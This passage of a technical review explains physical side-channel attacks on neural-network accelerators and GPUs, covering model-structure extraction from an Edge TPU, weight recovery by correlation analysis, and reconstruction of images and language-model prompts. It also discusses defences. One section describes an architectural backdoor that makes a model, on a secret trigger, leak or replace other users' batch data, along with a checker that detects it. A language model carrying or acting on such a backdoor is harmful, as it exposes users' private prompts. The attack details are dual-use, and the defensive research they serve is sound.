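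Each layer took about three hours, nearly all of it spent making templates. At that rate, MobileNet V1, with 28 layers, takes three and a half days, and the largest network in the tests, with 242 layers, takes about a month. The attack needs only one recording of the victim's model, so the model doesn't have to keep running all that time.

### Why this works on unfamiliar networks

Most earlier attacks of this kind relied on a machine-learning classifier that the attacker had trained on labelled traces. Such a classifier can choose only among the answers it has learned. Five of the attacks that Horváth and colleagues survey only rank known networks by how well each fits the trace. They would misidentify a company's new design as the known network it most resembles.

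Making templates for every possible design isn't practical because the number of designs multiplies with each layer. With 5,528 choices per layer, there are about 31 million possible pairs of first and second layers, and 169 billion possible sequences of three. TPUXtract avoids this by identifying each layer before the next, so three layers require only 3 × 5,528 = 16,584 templates. The attacker can make the second layer's templates only after identifying the first layer, so they have to be made during the attack.

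A serious mistake early on would give every later template the wrong input size. Kurian and colleagues report that their errors did not spread to later layers, but those errors were slight. For example, they read a layer with 965 outputs as having 963. Mistaking 8 filters for 32 would probably do more damage. The researchers suggest watching for a poor match and then going back to the next-best guess.

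Their claim that classifiers trained in advance fail on unknown models is also too broad. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on traces of randomly generated designs, and it reconstructed networks that were not in its training data. It identifies a sequence of layers and their settings from each trace, so it doesn't need a separate class for every complete network. To reduce the number of radio recordings they needed, they first trained it on logs of memory activity inside the GPU, which have a similar pattern and are easier to collect.

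Their attack also worked at up to six metres from a GPU, and through a wall. At that distance the useful signal comes from parts such as memory clocks, which radiate all the time. The network's use of memory varies the strength of this signal, as a voice does in AM radio. The attack identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. All five GPUs were powerful consumer models, whereas an Edge TPU uses about two watts at full speed, so it is unclear whether anyone could read a model's structure from one across a room.

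### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues tested TPUXtract on 18 networks that Coral offers for the Edge TPU. They wrote down each recovered structure as a sequence and counted how many entries they would have to insert, delete or replace to obtain the true one. Dividing by the length of the true sequence gives the error rate:

error rate = number of corrections / length of the true sequence

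The attack got one of MobileNet V2's 308 settings wrong (963 in place of 965), so its accuracy was 307/308, or 99.68%. It made no errors on MobileNet V3, which has 75 layers, or Inception V3, which has 95. On ResNet-50, which also has 75 layers by the researchers' count, its accuracy was 99.4%. The attack recovered 14 of the 18 networks without error, and its average accuracy across all 18 was 99.91%.

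This figure leaves out part of the structure. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones. The trace shows that such a layer exists, and one of its inputs clearly comes from the layer just before it, but the other could come from any earlier layer. When the combining layer adds its two inputs, an attacker could set the weights of possible sources to zero and see which change weakens the signal. That requires a way of altering the victim's model, which the researchers left to future work. When the layer joins its inputs together instead of adding them, setting the weights to zero makes no visible difference. For the accuracy tests, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. An attacker often could, because many networks follow familiar patterns, but an original design might not follow them.

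The published list of candidates also cannot account for all the results. Its kernels range from 2 by 2 to 7 by 7, but most convolutions in the standard ResNet-50 are 1 by 1. Kurian and colleagues note that an attacker can add settings to the list, and they presumably did so for these tests. Testing a longer list would take more than three hours per layer.

The attack recovered no weights, of which ResNet-50 has about 25 million. The 99.91% is therefore neither the share of the model that was stolen nor how often a copy would give the same answer as the original. The paper lists the lack of weights among its limitations and reports no test of a working copy.

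Public accounts described the result less carefully. NC State's press release said the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy", and Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, said they had recreated the working model "or a very close surrogate". SciTechDaily's *AI's Achilles' Heel* (2024) reported that the researchers had used the signals to "steal and replicate" models with the same accuracy. In Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, Ashley Kurian illustrated the danger with ChatGPT's billions of parameters and said that whoever steals it owns it. Parameters are mainly weights, which TPUXtract does not obtain. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the non-profit Atlas Computing, was more accurate in the same article. He called the extraction of an entire model's settings significant and advised anyone who runs models on devices without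 physical security to assume that others can learn their structure.

### What a structure is worth

A competitor who learns a model's structure can build an untrained network of the same shape. This saves the work of finding a design that is both accurate and fast enough for a small chip, but the competitor still needs data and computing time to train it. If the product uses a published design, as many do, the attack reveals little beyond which design it is. The attack most harms a company whose advantage is an unusual design.

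Knowing a model's structure may be more useful to an attacker who wants to fool the model or learn about its training data. Xiao and colleagues describe how an attacker who cannot see inside a model trains a substitute and tests attacks on it. For example, the attacker might look for stickers that make the substitute misread a stop sign, then try them on the real system. The more closely the substitute's structure matches the original's, the more often this succeeds. A good substitute also helps an attacker find out whether a particular person's records were in the training data.

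Attackers also use the structure to recover the weights. Every weight-recovery attack in Horváth and colleagues' survey either extracts the structure first or assumes that the attacker knows it. An accelerator's memory traffic can reveal the structure, as its radiation can. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues also used the Edge TPU's radiation to recover users' inputs.

### Protecting chips already in use

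The NC State team told Google about the attack. The usual remedies, such as metal shielding or circuits that draw the same current whatever the data, require new hardware, so they can't protect chips already in customers' devices. A defence proposed in 2025 and since revised changes the model instead, so it works on an unmodified Edge TPU. However, it is meant to protect the weights and does little to hide the structure.

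One defense is to train two or more versions of each layer's weights and pick one at random each time the network runs. During training, the computer also picks versions at random and updates only those, so that any combination of them works. An added penalty keeps the versions from becoming too similar. An attacker who averages thousands of recordings then no longer measures the same weights every time.

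Choosing between two versions would normally take an if-statement, which the Edge TPU's compiler rejects. The designers' first solution was to build one from ReLU, using the fact that it turns negative numbers into zero:

output = ReLU(r) · x + ReLU(−r) · y

The result is x if r is 1 and y if r is −1. With x = 7 and y = 4, setting r to −1 gives 0 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 4.

To measure the effect, the designers recorded the chip while it processed one fixed input many times, recorded it again with random inputs, and calculated a t-score. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. A score above 4.5 is the usual sign that the radiation depends on the data. Random switching leaves the difference about the same but increases the variation between recordings. If one version of a layer gives a signal of 10 and the other a signal of 14, the average is still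 12, but individual recordings now differ by up to four units. For two versions at a distance d from each other, the designers derive

t ≈ K / √(C · d² + C₀)

where K is the difference between the averages, C determines how strongly the distance counts, and C₀ represents the other variation. More distant versions therefore give a lower score.

They report that when the versions of a layer differ enough, the score falls below 4.5 for most of a network. In their larger tests, the highest scores within individual layers were still far above 4.5. The first four rows below come from a small network that processes colour photographs and has two versions of each layer. The last two come from EfficientNet, a larger network, with three versions of its first two layers.

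| Layer | Highest t-score without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, first convolution | 207 | 186 |
| Small network, second convolution | 542 | 280 |
| Small network, third convolution | 461 | 184 |
| Small network, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 |
| EfficientNet, first convolution | 511 | 146 |
| EfficientNet, second convolution | 285 | 146 |

A high score does not mean that anyone can extract the weights, and the first layer may score high because it handles the input directly. But the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker can offset a halved score by making four times as many, which may only take more time if they own the device.

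The designers report an accuracy loss below one percentage point and call the overhead moderate. In the 2025 tests on handwritten digits, the loss was between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The chip runs every version of a protected layer and keeps only one result, so two versions double both the arithmetic and the weights for that layer. If the extra weights don't fit on the chip, they go into external memory, where they are more exposed. The model's owner also has to train the network again, so anyone who has only the finished model can't use the defence.

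Another limit is that the random choices reach the chip as extra inputs alongside the picture. In an early test, the scores were about twice as high when the designers fixed these choices as when they left them random. An attacker who controls what the device sends to the chip, as in TPUXtract, might be able to fix them too.

The layers also remain recognisable. The designers used TPUXtract's methods to find them in the traces, because they had to align their recordings before comparing them. Kurian and colleagues suggest hiding the structure by inserting dummy operations at random points, running unrelated work at the same time, merging layers or changing their order, but they tested none of these. Reordering can help only where a network has parallel branches, since a layer can't start before its input is ready. Someone who can record the same network many times may be able to identify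 the dummy operations because their positions change between recordings.

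## Recovering the weights from electromagnetic emissions

An attacker who wants a network's weights has to combine thousands or even millions of recordings, because a single weight usually changes the signal by less than the noise in one recording. TPUXtract needed only one recording to recover a network's structure. The usual method for recovering weights is correlation analysis, which researchers first used to steal encryption keys. They have since used it to recover weights from microcontrollers, FPGAs and small GPUs, though the GPU attacks stopped far short of recovering a complete commercial network.

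### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so an attacker can try them all. The attacker sends the network many known inputs and records the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions each time. For each possible value, they calculate what the chip would have computed from each input, predict how strong the signal would have been, and compare the predictions with the recordings. The value whose predictions match best is probably the real weight. The attacker recovers the weights one at a time to keep the effort manageable, since guessing two 8-bit weights together would mean testing 65,536 combinations.

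The predictions require a leakage model, a rule that turns a number inside the chip into an expected signal. The Hamming-weight model counts the ones in the number's binary form and suits values that travel along shared wires. The Hamming-distance model counts the bits that change when a new value replaces an old one, so it suits registers.

Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight between 1 and 7, which is actually 3. The attacker sends the inputs 1, 5, 11 and 13 and measures signals of 7, 11, 6 and 12 in arbitrary units. For a guess of 3, the products are 3, 15, 33 and 39, or 11, 1111, 100001 and 100111 in binary, which contain 2, 4, 2 and 4 ones. The table gives the predicted counts of ones for every guess and their correlation with the measurements.

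| Input | Measured signal | Ones if the weight is 1, 2 or 4 | 3 or 6 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation | | 0.24 | 0.98 | −0.56 | 0.35 |

Only 3 and 6 fit well. The attacker can't tell them apart because doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end, which leaves the number of ones unchanged. Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021), in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, had a similar problem on a real circuit: the correct value of the first weight ranked only about 50th among the guesses. They kept the 50 best guesses and tested each one on the next multiplications, whose products the chip adds to a running total. In the toy example, suppose the next product is 1. For the input 1, the total is then 3 + 1 = 4 (binary 100) if the weight is 3, and 6 + 1 = 7 (binary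 111) if it is 6. The totals contain different numbers of ones, so the predictions for the two weights now differ.

Real signals are much noisier than this, but the weights stay fixed during inference, so the attacker can repeat the measurement many times. Averaging N recordings of the same input reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so 100 recordings cut it to a tenth. Using many different inputs has a similar effect, because the correlation for an unrelated guess typically differs from zero by only about 1/√N. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the correct weights had a correlation of 0.063. With 20,000 recordings, chance alone would typically produce about 0.007, so even this weak match stood out.

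Weights are easiest to recover from a microcontroller that does one multiplication at a time. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight with 171 electromagnetic recordings in 99% of attempts. They had first made 50,000 recordings of the same board running weights they chose, to learn what its signals looked like. They attacked only one weight, the first in a very small network, on a chip running at about 7 MHz.

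### What happens when many units work at once

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how many multiplication units must work at once for their mixed signals to defeat an attack that uses the whole chip's power consumption. They built a circuit on an FPGA in which every unit receives the same input but has a different weight. With one unit, about 20,000 power recordings were enough to recover the weights. With eight or more, some wrong guesses matched the recordings better than the right ones, even after 100,000 recordings. In a simulation without measurement noise, the limit was about 15 units.

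More recordings would probably not have helped. Averaging removes noise that varies at random, but the neighbouring units respond to the same input as the target, so their signals vary with the target's. The attacker can't predict their contribution without knowing their weights too. If the units work on unrelated inputs, their signals behave more like ordinary noise, so extra recordings do help. Brosch and colleagues conclude that when the units share an input, an attacker needs a small probe that picks up the radiation of only a few units.

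Li and colleagues attacked small systolic arrays that, like Google's TPU, keep the weights in place while the inputs flow through. They recovered all the weights of a single column of three units with 20,000 recordings. On a 3-by-3 grid, they recovered only the three weights in the last column from 460,000 recordings, and a simulation without noise gave the same result. They then loaded those three weights onto a second, identical device, recorded its signal for the same inputs, and subtracted it from the victim's recordings. This allowed them to recover the middle column, and they repeated the subtraction to recover the first. This took 40,000 recordings of the victim, and two recordings of the second device for each of them. The arrays ran at 1.5 MHz, slow enough for a modest oscilloscope to separate one clock cycle from the next.

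Commercial designs are harder to attack. Brosch and colleagues say that a 2024 attack by Gongye and colleagues on a highly parallel FPGA accelerator could recover weights only from filters with one input channel and one output channel, whereas a colour photograph has three input channels. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that another attack, NNLeak, extracted full models from an accelerator through several rounds of correlation.

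### Nearly ten thousand weights from a small GPU

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) were the first to recover a network's weights from a GPU's physical emissions. They attacked NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers with a built-in GPU that companies use to run neural networks in their products. They assumed an attacker who already knows the model's structure, can open the device, and owns an identical one for practice. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe between capacitors near the chip.

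The GPU can't compute a convolution in one step, so it builds up a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

If the attacker knows the previous total sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ, only the weight wⱼ is unknown. They guess it, calculate the new total and compare the predicted signal with the recordings, as in the toy example. The researchers disassembled the code generated by TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software, to find the order in which the GPU adds the products. To find when the chip uses each weight, they recorded the practice device with the weight fixed and again with it set at random, then looked for moments when the t-score exceeded 4.5.

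Horvath and colleagues attacked a Jetson Nano running a version of EfficientNet with 16-bit floating-point weights. They considered only values between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie, which left about 35,000 candidates per weight. The attacker had to know the inputs but did not have to choose them. Recording took ten days, and aligning the recordings took another day or two because the GPU's timing varies. Recovering each weight took at most 20 million recordings. They report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutional layers, including biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. The network's weights were random instead of trained, which should make little difference to the method.

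The Orin Nano used 8-bit weights, each with only 256 possible values, but one of its instructions multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products. An attacker may therefore have to guess four weights together, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. In the first layer, the attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs in which three of the four numbers are zero. Deeper layers receive the outputs of earlier layers. ReLU sets many of those outputs to zero, so an attacker could wait for suitable combinations, but the researchers did not try this. They recovered 316 weights, all from the first layer, with at most 3 million recordings.

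The 9,564 parameters are less than 0.2% of the roughly 5.3 million in the standard EfficientNet-B0. At the reported six minutes per weight, recovering the whole network would take about 60 years of computing on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. Horvath and colleagues consider this beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. Their estimate assumes that the attack works as well in deep layers as in the first two. The attack would also have to be very accurate, because the attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far, and mistakes would carry over into later layers.

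NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. A company that sells cameras or drones to the public can't easily follow this advice.

### When parallel units share a weight

Parallel units can also help the attacker. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers and are closer to a TPU's grid than ordinary GPU cores are. One instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the signal of one thread (one of the many strands of work that a GPU runs in parallel) and treated the rest as noise. But if 16 results depend on the same weight, one guess is enough to predict them all. The improved leakage model adds up the predictions:

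predicted signal = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where each HD is the Hamming distance between an old total and the new one that replaces it. In the circuit that Brosch and colleagues built, the neighbouring units had different weights and obscured the signal. Units that share a weight make the signal stronger.

Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. They give the average number of recordings as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrast this with the millions needed for *BarraCUDA*. This slightly overstates the difference, because *BarraCUDA* also averaged about 300,000 recordings for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, although it attacked ordinary cores running at a slower clock speed.

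Because a convolution reuses each weight across the image, one recording contains signals from many moments that depend on that weight. The researchers improved the attack further by combining three of these signals, which let them identify one weight after little more than 10,000 recordings. They still had to set three of every four inputs to zero.

### A language model from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also tried to read weights without opening the computer. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They placed an antenna 100 cm from the chip, with a pane of glass in between, and tuned a radio receiver to the chip's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. They used 4,000 inputs and averaged 500 recordings of each, for a total of 2 million recordings.

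The test assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group of eight and wanted only the last one, which had 5,106 plausible values. In tests on three of the model's weight matrices, the attack ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth. This is strong evidence that the computer leaks information about the weights, but the attack identified only one of the three weights outright, even with the other seven in each group known. The researchers call it "not yet practical".

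Without the seven known weights, the attacker would also have to guess the 32-bit sum of the other products, which raises the number of guesses to about 22 trillion per weight. Even then, the attack works only if the other inputs stay the same across recordings. Keeping them the same is difficult with a language model because it replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, so the attacker can't set those numbers one by one.

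According to the paper, an attacker may not need to steal all the weights. Many companies adapt an open model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, or about 4.2 million, LoRA might train two matrices of 2,048 by 8 and 8 by 2,048. Together these contain 32,768 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original. An attacker who downloads the open model would need to steal only those numbers.

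This makes the target much smaller and is probably the most realistic reason for a company to worry about weight recovery from a language model. But a model has many such matrices, and even one pair contains over a hundred times as many weights as the 288 recovered from the Tensor Cores. The researchers did not test the attack on LoRA weights.

### How far this is from a data-centre TPU

None of these experiments recovered weights from a TPU. The 3-by-3 array that Li and colleagues attacked is the closest in design, but it had nine multiply-accumulate units running at 1.5 MHz, while Google's first TPU had 65,536 running at 700 MHz. Each unit in such a grid has its own weight, so emissions from its neighbours mostly obscure its signal. Subtracting known columns one at a time worked for three columns, but with 256, the small errors left by each subtraction would add up. The attacker would also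 need a second TPU to practise on.

A probe over a small part of the grid would reduce the interference, but the attacker would have to remove the cooling from a running data-centre chip and keep the probe in place for days. For large GPUs, Horvath and colleagues suggest using several probes at once, which raises the cost. If the weights are unencrypted in memory, an attacker with that much access might find it easier to take them from there.

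A TPU's regular timing would help an attacker by making recordings easy to align, which took a day or more for the Jetson boards. Each weight also stays in its unit while a long series of inputs passes through, so one recording contains many signals that depend on that weight, and an attacker could combine them as in *Kraken*. Even so, an attack is much more likely to succeed first on a small edge accelerator.

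### Masking and shuffling

Correlation analysis fails if the attacker can't predict the numbers inside the chip. Masking makes them unpredictable by splitting each value into random parts, called shares. Suppose an activation is 77 and the chip calculates modulo 256, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 256. The chip picks a random number, say 200, as one share. The other share is 133, because 200 + 133 = 333, which leaves a remainder of 77. To multiply the activation by a weight of 3, the chip multiplies each share separately and gets 600 and 399, which leave 88 and 143. Their sum is 231, the same as 77 × 3. The attacker may know the 77 and guess the 3, but the chip picks a new random number each time, so the attacker can't predict the signal of either share.

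ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on whether a number is negative, which can't be determined from either share alone. One solution is Boolean masking, which splits numbers bit by bit. It handles signs well but makes arithmetic inefficient, since designers have to replace every logic gate in the multipliers and adders. Lee and colleagues report that directly masking the multiply-accumulate circuits this way, with three shares, increased an accelerator's energy use 37.9-fold.

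A more careful design reduced the energy use to 5.5 times that of an unprotected chip, with 64% more chip area. It allows only weights that are powers of two, so that the chip can multiply by shifting bits. This restriction barely affected accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but the networks tested were small. The extra energy use might be acceptable in a battery-powered medical sensor, which does few calculations, but it would be prohibitive in a data centre, where electricity is a major expense. Masked chips also need a constant supply of random bits.

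Shuffling usually adds less overhead. The chip does the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight it is using at a given moment. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of the number of possible positions. If a multiplication can occur at any of ten moments, an attack that took 20,000 recordings would take about 2 million. That would stop a casual attacker, but *BarraCUDA* used up to 20 million. Shuffling is also impossible on a chip that computes a whole layer at once, because the multiplications have no order to change.

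Brosch and colleagues suggest that accelerators with more than 15 units working on the same input may not need masking if designers only need to protect against measurements of the whole chip's power. This seems too optimistic as a general rule, because Li and colleagues overcame the interference between columns by using a second device, and a local probe avoids much of it. Designers could rely on parallelism to make an attack harder, but they would have to test how much protection it gives on their own chip.

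MACPruning is a lower-overhead defence that skips some of the multiplications so that recordings no longer line up, which makes the network's answer slightly less exact. *Double Strike* (2026) presents an attack on defences of this kind. Horvath and colleagues propose a simpler change for 16-bit networks, starting each running total at the layer's bias instead of at zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². The change would add almost no overhead, but an attacker with enough computing power could still try every combination.

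## Recovering users' inputs from a chip

Weights stay fixed, so an attacker who wants them can record millions of runs and average out the noise. But a user's photograph may pass through the chip only once, leaving the attacker with a single recording.

However, the attacker can do most of the work beforehand, because the model that processes the photograph doesn't change. Anyone who buys a second copy of the product gets the same model, even if they can't read its weights. In the profiling stage, the attacker runs known inputs on this copy, records its power use or radiation, and trains a neural network to infer the input from the recording. In the attack stage, they record the victim's device and give the recording to the trained network. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the attacker needs training data in advance, but needs much less data during the attack and doesn't have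 to make the victim's device repeat anything.

Profiling works only if the two devices leak in nearly the same way. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, reports that accelerators built on FPGAs meet this condition. His attacks reconstructed images and audio from small changes in supply voltage and also worked on other copies of the hardware.

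Physical access is harder to get for an attack on inputs than for one on weights, because the attacker has to measure a device while its users are using it, rather than buy one and take it home. That is more plausible for a shared terminal in a clinic than for a phone in someone's pocket. If the input reaches the accelerator over an unprotected wire, reading the wire is also easier than measuring radiation. Lee and colleagues consider these attacks particularly relevant when the sensor is on the chip.

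### Why the first layer gives images away

The first layer of an image network computes directly on the pixels, whereas later layers work on mixtures of them. As the kernel moves across a plain background, few bits change because neighbouring pixels are alike, but many change at once at the edge of an object. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack on a shared FPGA that used this difference to reconstruct pictures. The attacker needs to know the model's structure to tell when the first layer is running, but doesn't need the weights.

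Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, rebuilt an image with very simple arithmetic. Their chip multiplies inside its memory, using small electrical charges, which saves the energy of moving weights around. It processes 8-bit pixels one bit position at a time, starting with the lowest bit of all nine pixels under a 3-by-3 kernel. The more of those nine bits are ones, the more current it draws. The researchers converted the current for each bit position into a score s between 0 and 1 and added up the scores:

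brightness = 1·s₀ + 2·s₁ + 4·s₂ + … + 128·s₇

If all nine pixels have a brightness of 77 (binary 01001101), four of the scores are 1 and the sum is 1 + 4 + 8 + 64 = 77. If six pixels are 128 and three are 0, only the last score is nonzero. It is 6/9, which gives a brightness of 128 × 6/9, or about 85, so edges come out blurred.

They tried this on an MRI scan of a brain. The reconstruction had a similarity of 0.71 to the original, where 1 means identical, and it showed all the characteristic structures. Perfect measurements would have given 0.92. The attack required no profiling, only access to the chip's supply pins. But the scores are for a single scan, and a head against a dark background is an easy subject. Lee and colleagues note that attacks of this kind have mostly worked on simple images with plain backgrounds.

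Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, reconstructed everyday photographs as colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Their attacker places a voltage sensor on the same FPGA as the victim's circuit. When the measurements don't separate red, green and blue, they yield only a grey picture, which software enlarges and a trained model colours in. Some of the detail is therefore a plausible guess, and a red car might come out blue. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the victim's circuit ran only the first layer. Amazon still gives each cloud FPGA to one customer at a time, so the attack isn't yet possible there.

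Etim and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces each pixel value with a similar one that has a different number of ones in binary. For example, 127 and 128 look almost the same to the eye, but 127 has seven ones and 128 has one. The defence reduced the accuracy of the victim's model more than the attacker's. An attacker who retrained on altered images largely overcame it, because it makes the same substitutions in every image. They conclude that a robust version would have to vary the substitutions.

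### Images from an Edge TPU

Many of these experiments used circuits that the researchers had designed themselves. Pankner and colleagues attacked a commercial product, the same Google Edge TPU whose radiation had revealed model structures in TPUXtract. They assumed an attacker with physical access and built a set-up to record the chip's radiation at high resolution during inference.

Their attack combines profiling with a generative neural network, which produces images. During training, the network generates an image from a recording, and a loss function expresses the difference between that image and the true input as a single number, which training reduces. Pankner and colleagues designed a loss function specifically for this task. The choice matters because averaging the errors of all pixels tends to reward blurry images, which are never very wrong at any pixel. The method needs no leakage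 model, since the network learns from examples how the signal depends on the image. This helps greatly because Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design.

They report that the attack reconstructed images processed by different networks on the Edge TPU, and conclude that biometric and medical images on such devices are at risk. However, the results can look better than they are, because a generative network trained only on faces may draw a convincing face even from a recording that contains no information about the victim's picture. A fair test is whether the reconstruction resembles the victim's picture more than other pictures of the same kind. An attack that passes this test may still fail on kinds of images missing from its training data.

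### When the label is enough

An attacker may not need the picture. The answer "benign" or "malignant" is a single bit, compared with about 1.2 million bits in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but it may be the most sensitive fact about the patient. Etim and colleagues also give the examples of a co-tenant learning what kind of identity document a bank is checking, or which road scenarios a carmaker is testing.

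Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions*, built their attack on this idea. During profiling, they label each recording with a private attribute of the input, such as its class, and train a network to predict that attribute directly. Meyers showed that a malicious model supplier can make the attack easier by training the model to strengthen the link between its answers and its power use. An observer can then read off the labels without any change to the hardware.

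Accuracy figures for such attacks can mislead when the sensitive label is rare. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a malignant growth, and an attack is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. It correctly flags 9 of the ill patients but also flags 99 healthy ones, so a flagged patient is probably healthy. Still, a flagged patient has about an 8% chance of being ill, compared with 1% for patients overall, which an unscrupulous insurer might find useful.

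### Reading a language model's words

People sometimes run a language model on their own device to keep their questions private. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues showed that a probe near the processor can pick up some of the words. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The model ran on the CPU rather than an accelerator, but the calculation they targeted is part of every model of this type.

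Before choosing each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. It then multiplies h by a large matrix W to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W · h

In this model, h has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so this step takes about 263 million multiplications. It lasted 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. Each number in h is used in 128,256 of the multiplications, which probably helps explain why a single recording can reveal so much.

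In the first attack, a classifier tried to identify which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression", the model was producing. It was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The researchers made about 2,400 recordings of each word, but 250 per word were enough for 89% accuracy.

The classifier can only choose among words it was trained on. The second attack therefore estimates h from the recording and multiplies it by W, which is public, to rank the whole vocabulary. For the 50 familiar words, the correct token came first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words missing from the training data, the best version put the correct token among its first 100 guesses in 67% of cases, but never among its first five. This is too imprecise to transcribe a conversation, but it may reveal the subject. In an earlier version, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

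The third attack tries to recover the user's prompt. The hidden state depends on everything the model has read, so the researchers trained a second language model to turn hidden states back into prompts. They generated about 2.6 million training examples in software, without any measurements. When run on real recordings, the attack recovered the sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 prompts. For instance, it reconstructed a request to say "hello pregnancy" as a differently worded request to repeat the same phrase.

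These prompts were unusually easy to recover. Each asked the model to say "hello" followed by one of the sensitive words, and the researchers took their measurements while the model was producing that word. The attack may therefore have recovered the model's output more than the user's prompt. The researchers' comparison of hidden states supports this, since the states were more similar when prompts shared the sensitive word but not the wording (0.82) than when they shared the wording but not the word (0.71). The method has not been tested on ordinary questions, such as one about someone's symptoms.

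The researchers also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a signal from the software to mark the start of the calculation. A real attacker would have to find that moment in the recording and cope with a changing clock. Alhalawani and colleagues think this is feasible, but expect GPUs to be harder to attack because they run faster and do more in parallel. The same probably applies to dedicated accelerators. The researchers suggest shielding, masking and shuffling as defences, but did not test any of them.

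### Leaks between users in one batch

A user's input can also leak to another customer without any measurement. Accelerators often process several users' requests together as a batch, so that each weight they load can be used for every request. The answer to one request should never depend on another. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, showed how a manipulated model can make one user's answer depend on another user's input.

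The attacker adds a few operations to the model's structure before the operator installs it. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, and then copies data from one user's place in the batch to another's. The attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it with their own. Both attacks always work once the trigger is active, but neither reveals the other user's prompt. To get the prompt, the attacker changes the model's internal values so that the model repeats the prompt in its answer. With the best choice of layer, this worked in 88% to 100% of attempts on three small language models, compared with 5% to 8% for the unmodified models.

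The attacker can't choose whose request ends up in the same batch, so the attack is better suited to indiscriminate theft than to spying on a particular person. The attacker must also have an opportunity to alter the model. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert published models to other formats and redistribute them. Hardware isolation may not help, since the copying happens inside an authorized computation.

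The structure is open to inspection, however, and this makes a strong defence possible. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that gives every user in a batch a number and follows these numbers through each operation in the model. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest number of the users who could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the program combines their labels:

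(a, b) and (c, d) → (min(a, c), max(b, d))

A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2). Adding a value from user 5 changes the label to (2, 5), and the two different numbers show that the users' data have mixed. The label doesn't show whether users 3 and 4 are also involved, but one unwanted influence is enough to reject the model. If every output's label contains only its own user's number, the program has proved that the model's structure keeps users' data separate.

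Küchler and colleagues checked 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. Their program proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. It couldn't judge the rest, in some cases because they use operations it doesn't yet cover. The leaks were accidental and came from dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to 8 bits using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the rounding steps are about 0.004 apart. If another user's request contains a 10, the steps are about 0.04 apart, and a 0.50 in the first user's request becomes 0.51. The researchers consider the leaks hard to exploit.

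Checking took at most 30 minutes per file, and an operator needs to check each model only once. But a proof covers only one set of input sizes, so the operator has to check every variant in use. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the model faithfully, and it doesn't cover timing.

### Computing on encrypted inputs

Fully homomorphic encryption keeps the readable input off the server. The user encrypts the input, the server runs the model on the encrypted input, and only the user can decrypt the result.

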